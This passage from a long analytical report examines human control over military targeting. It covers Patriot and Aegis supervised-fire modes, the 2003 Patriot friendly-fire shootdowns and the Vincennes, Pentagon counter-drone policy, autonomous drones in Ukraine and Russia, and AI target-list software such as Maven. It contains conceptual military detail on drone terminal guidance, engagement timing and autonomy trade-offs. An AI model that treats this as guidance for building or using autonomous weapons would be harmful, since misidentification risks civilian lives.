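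The Kabul strike is harder for supporters of human approval to explain. A human approved it, investigators had access to all the data, and a general said he was responsible, but nobody was penalised. One reason is that an honest mistake is not usually a war crime. Article 36 (2022), a British campaign group, uses Uruzgan to criticise the assumption that civilian deaths are regrettable but acceptable whenever an attack was lawful. Another reason is that many people each contributed a little to the mistake, and a hybrid system would add the software's designers and testers to that group.

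The Air Force's inspector general investigated an operation in which the Air Force had a stake, and commanders then decided whether to discipline their own people. An outside investigator might have reached the same conclusion, but the public would have had more reason to believe it. Publishing the evidence would also have let others judge whether the mistake was as reasonable as the inspector general thought.

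Both cases also suggest that approvers should hear doubts about a target directly, from someone whose job is to argue that the target is innocent. In Uruzgan, the screeners noticed a child more than three hours before the attack, but their warning had to pass through a crew that expected to find fighters. Software could help by alerting the commander to possible children as readily as to possible rifles. Its designers would have to make it search for reasons not to attack, but armed forces more often buy software to find targets.

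## Patriot, Aegis and other air defences that fire under supervision

The Americans who watched the convoy in Uruzgan and the car in Kabul had hours to notice the children, but a warship's crew may have less than a minute between detecting a missile and being hit. Decades ago, navies and armies therefore began to build defences that fire by themselves, with crews supervising the weapon instead of approving each shot. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021) cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems, with varying levels of automation.

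### How much time a crew has

The time available, *t*, is roughly the distance at which the radar detects the missile, *d*, divided by the missile's speed, *v*:

*t* = *d* / *v*

A missile detected 25 kilometres away arrives in about 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, and in about 28 seconds at 900 metres per second. A more powerful radar on the ship would often add little warning time, because a missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon until it is roughly 25 kilometres away.

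The crew has only part of this time to decide. Suppose the software needs five seconds to classify the missile, and an interceptor flying at 1,000 metres per second must hit it at least five kilometres from the ship. The interceptor needs another five seconds to fly that far. That leaves the crew about 57 seconds to decide about the slower missile and about 12 for the faster one. If ten of the faster missiles arrive together and one officer must approve each shot in turn, the officer has just over a second for each.

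Ballistic missiles are harder still. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) considers the interception process too complex and too fast for people to take part in directly. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had by then worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, is otherwise sceptical of automation.

### What the operator can stop

How much an operator can stop depends on the weapon and the mode.

Patriot is a ground-based American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Its crew writes rules in advance that describe a threat by features such as speed, height and course. Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that is a ship's last defence.

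| Weapon and mode | What starts an attack | What the operator can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | An operator authorises it | Any launch, by withholding approval, and a missile already in flight |
| Patriot, automatic | Software, unless an operator halts it | A launch, if the operator is quick enough, and a missile already in flight |
| Aegis, most modes | A sailor approves it | Any launch, by withholding approval |
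| Aegis, "Auto-Special" | Software, when an object fits the crew's rules | Launches, by means of a switch that blocks them |
| Phalanx, manual | An operator presses the button | Any burst, by not pressing it |
| Phalanx, automatic | The gun's own radar and computer | The gun, but not the rounds it has already fired |

The operator is in the loop in the manual and semi-automatic modes, and on the loop in the automatic ones. The choice of mode depends on the surroundings as well as the speed of the threat. Operators of the C-RAM system, which uses a land version of the Phalanx gun, must approve each engagement because helicopters come and go around a base. A ship at sea can usually keep friendly aircraft out of the gun's short range.

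According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched it on to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system. Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers in 1992, to no effect. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) describes how Patriot's crews went from operating the weapon to supervising it "by degrees", as the Army added technology to cope with new threats. This is close to the piecemeal change that Sharkey predicted. The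 Army did not revise the crews' training to match their new role.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them on the radar screen. The system queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no answer. The crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

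The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered those in use worldwide, rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery might still have recognised a second, unencrypted signal, but it did not have the codes loaded. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

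The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

Hawley's 2007 report puts the time at less than ten seconds. Neither source explains the difference, and the two figures may be measured from different moments. FlightGlobal reports that the crew destroyed the aircraft from a range of 25 kilometres. A jet flying at 300 metres per second would take 83 seconds to cover that distance, but a fast missile might take less than 30, so the wrong label probably also made the danger seem more urgent than it was.

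Both FlightGlobal and the Ministry of Defence describe the battery as operating autonomously. The ministry means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, and says that the crew launched the missile. If so, people made the final decision, but with little information beyond the software's mistaken label.

After this shootdown, commanders had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could not fire until someone had taken a second look. The new procedure failed on 2 April. In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit an American F/A-18, killing its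 pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he flew back to his aircraft carrier.

The official summary, as described in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, states that two batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures, but it does not explain why. If Hawley is right, there was a second look, but the officer in effect approved an attack without knowing it, because the officer did not understand what the weapon would do after the order.

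American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. In nine they intercepted ballistic missiles, and in the other two they killed three allied or American airmen. That is an error rate of 18%, though 11 engagements are too few for a reliable estimate.

Nobody seems to have been punished. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules. In the second case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a recommendation Hawley considered unfair. Central Command decided against any discipline, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. White's father, an Air Force veteran, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible." Hawley traces the mistakes to decisions that developers, trainers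 and commanders had made years earlier.

### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in wartime, took away their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This is a rare case of an armed force moving people back from supervising a weapon to approving each attack, and it counts against the idea that the change goes only one way. The restriction also did little harm. Hawley writes that it in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, but that luckily there were no more of them to shoot down. The restriction was still in place in 2017, but the Air Force might not have kept it through a war with daily missile attacks.

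The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the military had given Patriot too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. In extracts quoted by Hawley, the board asked for "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy" and for training with "unbriefed surprises". The Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The British inquiry led to recommendations for a transponder check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

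These measures did not solve the problem. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Crews did not stay in the job long enough to become experts. He concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode. He also doubted that anyone could stay alert through a day of boredom to be ready for one minute of panic.

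### The Vincennes

People can also make the fatal mistake when the software is right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew of the *Vincennes* came to believe it was an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

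Aegis had recorded that the aircraft was climbing, and the aircraft was transmitting a civilian code. The US Navy's investigation concluded that the data were accurate and that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted them to fit the attack they expected. The captain acted on what he was told, as the Army captain in Uruzgan did 22 years later. The large screens in front of the senior officers did not show altitude, so the officers depended on someone reading it out, and the readings they heard were wrong.

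The case is awkward for both sides of the debate. Human decision-making did not protect the airliner, even with several minutes and correct data. The automatic mode might not have spared it either, because that would have depended on the rules the crew had written for it, and broad rules in a computer led to the Tornado being shot down. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts published by Drone Wars UK, examines the Iran Air and Patriot cases alongside two more airliners shot down by air defences, over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

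### Drone swarms and the Pentagon's guidance

Drones are a different problem because they are slow but numerous. A small drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover five kilometres, which is enough time for an operator to approve a shot. But if forty arrive together and the operator needs five seconds for each, the approvals alone take 200 seconds. A base could add operators, approve an attack on the whole swarm at once, or let software shoot at every drone in a marked area while a person watches. The last option needs the fewest people. Hawley accepts a high level of automation against mass missile attacks because operators who try to control each shot may be overwhelmed. The same reasoning applies to large swarms of drones.

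Some American officers thought that policy required a person to authorise each engagement. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone weapons, said so in 2021. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) replied that he was "simply wrong", and that such defences were exempt from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. This misunderstanding may have done more than the policy itself to keep people in the loop for a time.

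Since then the Pentagon has loosened other restrictions on defending bases at home. According to Breaking Defense (2026), commanders could previously act against a drone only inside a base's fence line. Guidance that Defense Secretary Hegseth signed in December 2025 lets them act further out and treats unauthorised surveillance of a protected site as a threat. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the US Homeland*, a fact sheet issued under the Pentagon's new name, says the department avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to give commanders flexibility. The policy widens what a commander may choose to shoot down, but does not address whether software may make that choice.

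Hegseth followed this with a memorandum, dated 28 September 2026, on buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). He issued a corrected version on 5 November, with changes mostly to which lawyers handle the reviews. Officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates them (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

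The memorandum does not itself authorise more supervised or unsupervised fire. It leaves the policies on operational use unchanged, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), which summarises the original version. The memorandum's effect on human oversight is likely to be indirect. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days, and the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Weapons with automatic modes may therefore reach bases sooner, with less scrutiny of classification criteria like those that failed in 2003. Officials must also justify any refusal in writing, which gives them a reason to approve doubtful requests.

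Other measures may reduce the risk of mistakes. The Department of War reported in early 2026 that the task force had licensed a common command system to give units a shared picture of the airspace, which the Patriot crew in Kuwait lacked. In November five departments agreed to involve the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aviation, when they develop counter-drone systems. According to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Sign Counter-Drone Agreement Led by White House Task Force* (2026), the agency will assess the safety of proposed systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks they need more precautions. The agency can do little about how systems are tested for war abroad. Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hasty rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomy policy could endanger American troops and allies, as Patriot has done.

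### A stable exception or a precedent

Many people who want human approval for other attacks accept supervised missile defence. An article in War on the Rocks argues that keeping a person in the loop sometimes works less well, as in ship self-defence. An incoming missile has no one on board, and waiting for approval to shoot it down may get the ship's crew killed. Automatic defence against missiles also did not lead quickly to automatic attacks on people. More than twenty years after Phalanx went to sea, people still had to approve every Predator strike.

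Bode and Watts take the opposing view that decades of using automated air defences have "incrementally diminished" meaningful human control in particular situations, and so set a poor standard for other weapons. If a minute in front of a screen counts as control over a Patriot, a government can claim that it counts as control over an attack drone too. Hawley's experience supports the claim that human control has diminished. American air defences had to operate under "positive human control" for about two decades, but nobody clearly defined the phrase, and officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. It is harder to show that governments rely on that precedent for offensive weapons, because jamming and cost give them other reasons to automate those.

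Whether supervised fire is justified depends more on how many harmless things resemble the target than on whether the weapon is defensive. Patriot was defending troops in 2003, and everyone it killed was on its own side. Supervised fire is easiest to justify against an object flying towards a warship at 900 metres per second just above the waves, because few harmless objects do that. But many harmless aircraft descend towards an airbase, and a drone near an American base may belong to a spy, a farmer or a child. Supervised fire is much harder to justify over a town, where falling wreckage could also hurt people.

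The exception can also widen without anyone deciding that it should. The Army built Patriot to shoot down aircraft, then used it mainly against ballistic missiles, and by 2007 expected it to face cruise missiles and drones as well. Each new kind of target gave the software more chances to mistake one kind of object for another. Hegseth's guidance still allows a new safety review when a material change creates a new risk, but someone has to notice the change. Patriot's crews became supervisors so gradually that the Army kept training them as operators.

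## Drones that can attack without a radio link, from Harpy to Ukraine

An air-defence radar has to transmit to work, and few harmless objects transmit the same kind of signal. This makes radars easy targets for the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that since the early 1990s has been able to detect and destroy a radar without an operator selecting it. According to Just Security, the Harpy is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The crew decides where and when to launch it. After that, it needs no radio link, because nobody has to look at a picture or trigger the attack.

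The Harpy is older than Sparrow's 2007 paper, so it is no better evidence than the Phalanx gun that human approval is eroding. But it shows that armed forces would let a machine choose targets in attack as well as defence when the targets were easy to recognise. The Harpy recognises only the radar, so it cannot tell whether the radar is in an empty field or beside a school.

Finding targets with a camera is harder than homing in on radar signals. According to a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that searches with a camera, was used in Libya's second civil war to find and attack supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted fully autonomously. Their maker, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes.

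The missing connection does not settle the dispute, because a drone can hit a target without a link whether or not it chose that target itself. An operator may have picked out a truck on the screen and let the software finish the attack after the link ended. Or the operator may have sent the drone to attack whatever it recognised, in which case the machine chose the target. Much of the evidence from Ukraine is ambiguous in the same way.

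### Jamming and the last kilometre

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. If a jammer drowns out the radio signal, the pilot loses the video, and a drone that cannot continue alone crashes or flies past its target. The signal also weakens as the drone descends, which is when the pilot needs it most.

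Engineers responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot chooses the target and software flies the last stretch. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the think tank CSIS, found that the software raised the share of drones that reached their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. It also reports that the number of drones needed per target fell from eight or nine to one or two.

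These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the software, not from a controlled trial. A "hit" could mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Still, an army short of soldiers would find it hard to refuse even half that improvement. Training takes between 30 minutes and a day, so the army can use people who would never have become skilled pilots.

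In 2024, however, such drones were still rare. That year Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built.

### Where the choice of target would pass to the machine

The equipment is simple. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes a module, sometimes a camera and a chip, that technicians attach to an ordinary FPV drone. The table compares an attack using terminal guidance with one in which the software also chooses the target.

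| Step | Terminal guidance | Software chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the area | A pilot flies the drone, sometimes with help from software | Software follows a programmed route |
| Search | Software may mark possible targets on the pilot's screen | Software looks for the kinds of object it has learned to recognise |
| Choose | The pilot locks on to one object | Software locks on to an object that matches |
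| Follow | Software tracks the object from one video frame to the next | The same |
| Strike | Software steers the drone into the object, with or without a link | The same |

At the third step, the drone, rather than the pilot, chooses the target. A drone whose software can already recognise, track and steer into a tank might need only a software update, or a different setting before launch, to attack one that the pilot hasn't selected.

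With terminal guidance, a pilot who chooses the target may still be unable to call off the attack, because jamming could cut the radio link after the drone locks on. According to CSIS, the distance at which drones can recognise and lock on to a target grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. Better software therefore lets the pilot choose the target from further away, but it also lengthens the time in which jamming could prevent a recall. At an assumed speed of 30 metres per second, the drone would fly for 10 seconds after locking on from 300 metres, 33 seconds from one kilometre and 67 seconds from two.

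The software may also lose track of the target. Suppose a pilot locks on to a truck, the truck passes behind a barn, and a similar truck emerges from the other side. If the drone attacks the second truck, it has in effect chosen a new target, even though a person approved the attack. Designers could make the drone abandon the attack whenever the software can't confirm that it has found the same truck, but it would then also abandon some attacks that would have hit the right truck.

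The AeroVironment Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, is at the more cautious end of this range. Just Security reports that earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the link, but that operators mostly flew them by hand and gave up control only in the final dive.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, went further. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its course after losing the signal, identify and rank targets with its own camera, and detonate on impact. If an operator selected a row of parked bombers and the software picked one of them, the Pentagon would probably call that semi-autonomous, because the operator had selected a specific group of targets. It is less clear how many drones actually finished their attacks alone.

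The risk of a mistake was fairly low because a parked bomber is easy to recognize and does not move into civilian traffic. Spiderweb is therefore good evidence that software can help finish a strike at long range, but not that it could safely choose targets in a town.

### Russia's V2U

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition. The service first spotted the drone at a military event in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the service as saying that the V2U's key feature was "its ability to autonomously search for and select targets". The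 drone carries a Chinese minicomputer built around the Jetson Orin, a small computing module made by the American company Nvidia.

In early 2025 experts outside the two armed forces did not think such weapons were in use. In March CSIS wrote that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" because the technology was not good enough. Its researcher Kateryna Bondar said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" had not been deployed in Ukraine, at least not yet. If Ukrainian intelligence is right, the V2U had already been flying for several weeks. Public knowledge can lag well behind practice in a war, so there may be other cases that are not yet known.

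Four years into the invasion, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* changed that assessment. It judges that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. It cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2U drones, which lacked the components an operator would need to control them but had enough computing power to recognise targets. It also cites reports that the drones flew where jamming was heavy, selected targets independently, and seemed to coordinate in groups by recognising markings painted on one another.

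Other accounts of the V2U differ. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that operators can take manual control through the SIM card of a Ukrainian mobile operator. Calibre Defence also reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, a pilot can fly it as an FPV drone. Russia may have built several versions, or fitted the SIM card to only some drones. A person may have chosen the targets of a drone with a mobile connection, at least where there was a signal, but without the connection the drone would have to choose its own targets or not attack.

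There is little reliable evidence about numbers. The trade site iHLS says Russia "appears" to test between 20 and 50 V2Us a day and to update their software weekly. Even 50 a day would be less than 1% of the roughly 5,400 drones of all kinds that Ukraine built on an average day in 2024.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians by choosing their own*, which summarises his account, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters from near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar on a programmed flight of three to five kilometres, which took about ten minutes. The drones then switched to "Terminator mode" and searched for targets by themselves.

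Kokhanovskyy said nobody could see the drones' video or communicate with them. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026). Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

This account comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones for a living. According to a Hungarian report, PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, his present company took no part in the test, though he says he has first-hand information about it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably never will. On the other hand, he was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian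 embassy, and he described a modest result and a project that then stalled, whereas someone inventing a sales pitch would probably have claimed more.

If the account is accurate, the drones were out-of-the-loop weapons in the strictest sense. The soldiers who launched them chose an area and accepted the death of anyone in it. Such an order might be defensible for a trench line known to be full of enemy troops, but a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender would have had no protection unless the software could recognise his condition or intent. Nobody could check afterwards what the drones had detected, and the Russians' deaths were inferred from what the later drones filmed.

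The test may have disappointed the army as well. Hitting two soldiers and a truck with ten drones is a poor result compared with the 70–80% hit rate that CSIS reports for drones with navigation software, although nobody knows how many Russians were there to find. An academic who commented on the test for New Scientist inferred that it had shown people to be more effective when they stay in the loop. Kokhanovskyy instead blames the government's restrictions for the project's failure to progress.

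The sources describe those restrictions differently. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, which cannot be literally true, since Ukraine buys drones with terminal guidance. dev.ua more plausibly limits the ban to attacks on enemy personnel. It also mentions reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked vehicles, but not infantry, without human help. The government seems to distinguish between attacks on machines and attacks on people, as many supporters of human approval would, though destroying an occupied vehicle is likely to kill the people inside.

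### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. That day, РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* reported two dead and nine wounded, and the death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

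The New York Times reported in August that the drone had chosen its own target, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft, flying in a group of about six. None was transmitting radio signals. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and investigators found Jetson Orin modules inside them. The module in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read it. They found terrain images the drone could use to stay on course and code for the kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

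They concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and then find a propane tank there by itself. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching a tank.

The missing antennas and radio silence suggest that nobody was controlling the drone at the end, but the same could be true of a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates. The case that the drone chose its target depends mainly on an examination of its code by Ukrainian experts, who belong to one side in the war. Reporters photographed modules in the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were. This shows which computer those drones carried, but not whether it chose their targets.

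Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. But the CSIS study of Russia had already said Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". The earlier casualties may have been injuries, or deaths that nobody could firmly attribute to the software.

The drone might be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, although the press called it fully autonomous. It could qualify as semi-autonomous if an operator selected the propane tanks at one particular petrol station, because those tanks could count as a specific target group. The drone clearly fails the stricter rule of final human approval, because nobody authorised the attack on a particular tank or could have stopped it.

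Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, uses the case to argue that the law has a gap. He asks who intended the deaths, since the operators had "selected a target category, not a victim". Because criminal law generally requires intent, he thinks courts would be unlikely to convict a commander whose weapon killed unforeseeably while nobody was watching.

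The argument applies better to the Bakhmut test than to Zaporizhzhia. Whoever sent explosive drones to a petrol station in a city could easily foresee that people would be there, whatever the software did on arrival. A prosecutor may never identify or arrest the senders, but the same is true of many attacks with ordinary missiles. The drone's independence did make one difference, because a pilot watching the video could have steered away on seeing that the drone would miss the tanks and hit bystanders, as the American airman over Kosovo steered his weapon into a field.

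Such attacks may also become harder to investigate. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a link may leave no operator logs or video. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that some of the drones failed to explode and that the module was readable. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it. If Russian developers do the same, investigators may learn little more from future wrecks than the brand of the computer.

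### What keeps people choosing targets

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that both sides have adopted fibre-optic drones, which unreel a thin glass cable that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. A jammer cannot affect the cable, so the pilot can watch the target until impact and turn away at the last moment. This gives the pilot more control than terminal guidance does. However, the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, and War Room reports that countermeasures are already in development. Each drone also ties up a pilot, so fibre-optic drones are a better answer to jamming than to a shortage of soldiers.

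Misidentification is another reason to keep the pilot. According to Calibre Defence, software can easily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, which look unlike anything else on the battlefield. But both armies rely heavily on civilian vehicles to reach the front. A drone could hardly tell a van full of soldiers from a van full of evacuees unless it saw people in uniform climb in. A pilot might make the same mistake, but can use other information, such as a report that the road is closed to civilians.

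CSIS reports that AI can see through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but struggles with bad weather, fast-moving vehicles and some camouflage. Developers have to keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its methods. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets or adapt the software to new surroundings, and generally needed some communication with the operator.

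Cost is a weaker objection to terminal guidance than it first appears. Suppose a drone costs *C* and a guidance module costs *m*, and the module raises the hit rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The module reduces the cost of each hit as long as:

*m* < *C*(*p*₂/*p*₁ − 1)

At the midpoints of CSIS's ranges, 15% and 75%, the module lowers the cost per hit if its price is less than four times the drone's. For a drone with an assumed price of $500, that limit is $2,000, and a Jetson Orin costs several hundred dollars.

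Letting the software choose the target as well could raise the hit rate much less. A drone that already hits 75% of the time can improve by at most a third, and it may do worse if it attacks wrecks and decoys. The larger benefit would be needing fewer people, because one soldier could launch many drones without piloting any of them. An army might therefore adopt terminal guidance because of jamming, but later let the software choose targets because it has too few pilots.

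Armed forces have also been reluctant to take that step. CSIS found through interviews in Ukraine that decisions to engage remained "squarely in the human domain", even though the army wanted as much autonomy as possible in other functions. When Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi in December 2024 using only ground robots and drones, people operated the machines remotely and still made the decisions.

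That reluctance may be fading. Officials at the press event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. According to Meduza, Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, though nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Ukrainian companies are also developing autonomous interceptors to shoot down enemy drones. The interceptors raise fewer objections because their targets have no one on board, but they give developers practice with software that picks its own targets.

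### How far the war bears out Sparrow's point about the link

The war in Ukraine has shown that the radio link is a weak point, as Sparrow argued. Jamming made manual control so unreliable that both sides looked for ways to do without a link.

It is less clear that weak radio links lead armed forces to let drones choose their own targets. According to Meduza's summary of the New York Times report, until the recent experiments both sides used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target. Terminal guidance and fibre-optic cable solved much of the problem that Sparrow expected full autonomy to solve. With terminal guidance, the operator often needs only a brief connection at the right moment.

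That solution works only if the link lasts until the pilot can see the target. Suppose jammers cover the last five kilometres and the software can lock on only within one kilometre of the target. The drone must then fly four kilometres without a link, which takes over two minutes at 30 metres per second, and no pilot can see what is there when it arrives. A person can choose a fixed target such as a bridge before launch, but if the target is a truck that moves every hour, the army must control the drone by cable, give up the attack or let the software choose. Sparrow's argument is strongest for moving targets far behind the front.

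Russia appears to have let software choose the targets in some attacks by its V2U and Molniya drones. Jamming of the radio link is a likely reason, and CSIS cites it along with jamming of satellite navigation and heavy losses. A drone that transmits nothing is also harder to detect, and one that needs no pilot saves labour. Sparrow expected all of these pressures, so the Russian drones are better evidence for his overall forecast than for the argument about the radio link alone.

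Ukraine fits his argument less well. If Kokhanovskyy is telling the truth, Ukraine could send drones to hunt soldiers by 2024, but mostly held back for two years despite being outnumbered and constantly jammed. According to Small Wars Journal, commanders may come to see removing human control as a practical necessity before any government approves it. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will end targeting by humans completely. The talks about loosening the ban suggest that both may be right. If Ukraine lifts it because Russian drones no longer wait for a pilot, that would be the competition Sparrow described. But if it keeps the ban through further years of such attacks, it will have shown that an army can keep fighting despite the disadvantage of leaving the choice to humans.

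## Target lists made by AI in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, people made the final decision to attack, but software helped determine which targets they considered. These decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets and do not fire. The officers who act on the recommendations are in the loop, but whether their approval is more than nominal depends on how fast the recommendations arrive and how much of the evidence behind them the officers see.

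### How software builds a target list

The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described it at a Palantir conference in March 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises his account. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can identify the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, then propose ways to attack, including the direction of approach and the munition.

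| Step | What the software does | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Combines images, signals and older records | How recent and reliable the records are |
| Nominate | Marks a person, vehicle or building as a possible target | Whether the evidence supports the label |
| Rank | Puts the targets in order | Whether the order makes sense, and what is missing |
| Plan | Proposes a unit, a weapon and a direction of attack | The likely harm to civilians |
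| Approve | Presents the plan to a commander | All of the above, if there is time |

US Army Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, who works with AI, writes in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it, and a commander makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, promised during the war on Iran that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

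Far fewer people now handle the evidence before it reaches the commander. CSET reports that, with Maven, 20 people in an Army corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Most of the people no longer involved would not have had the authority to approve a strike, but any of them might have noticed something wrong in a file.

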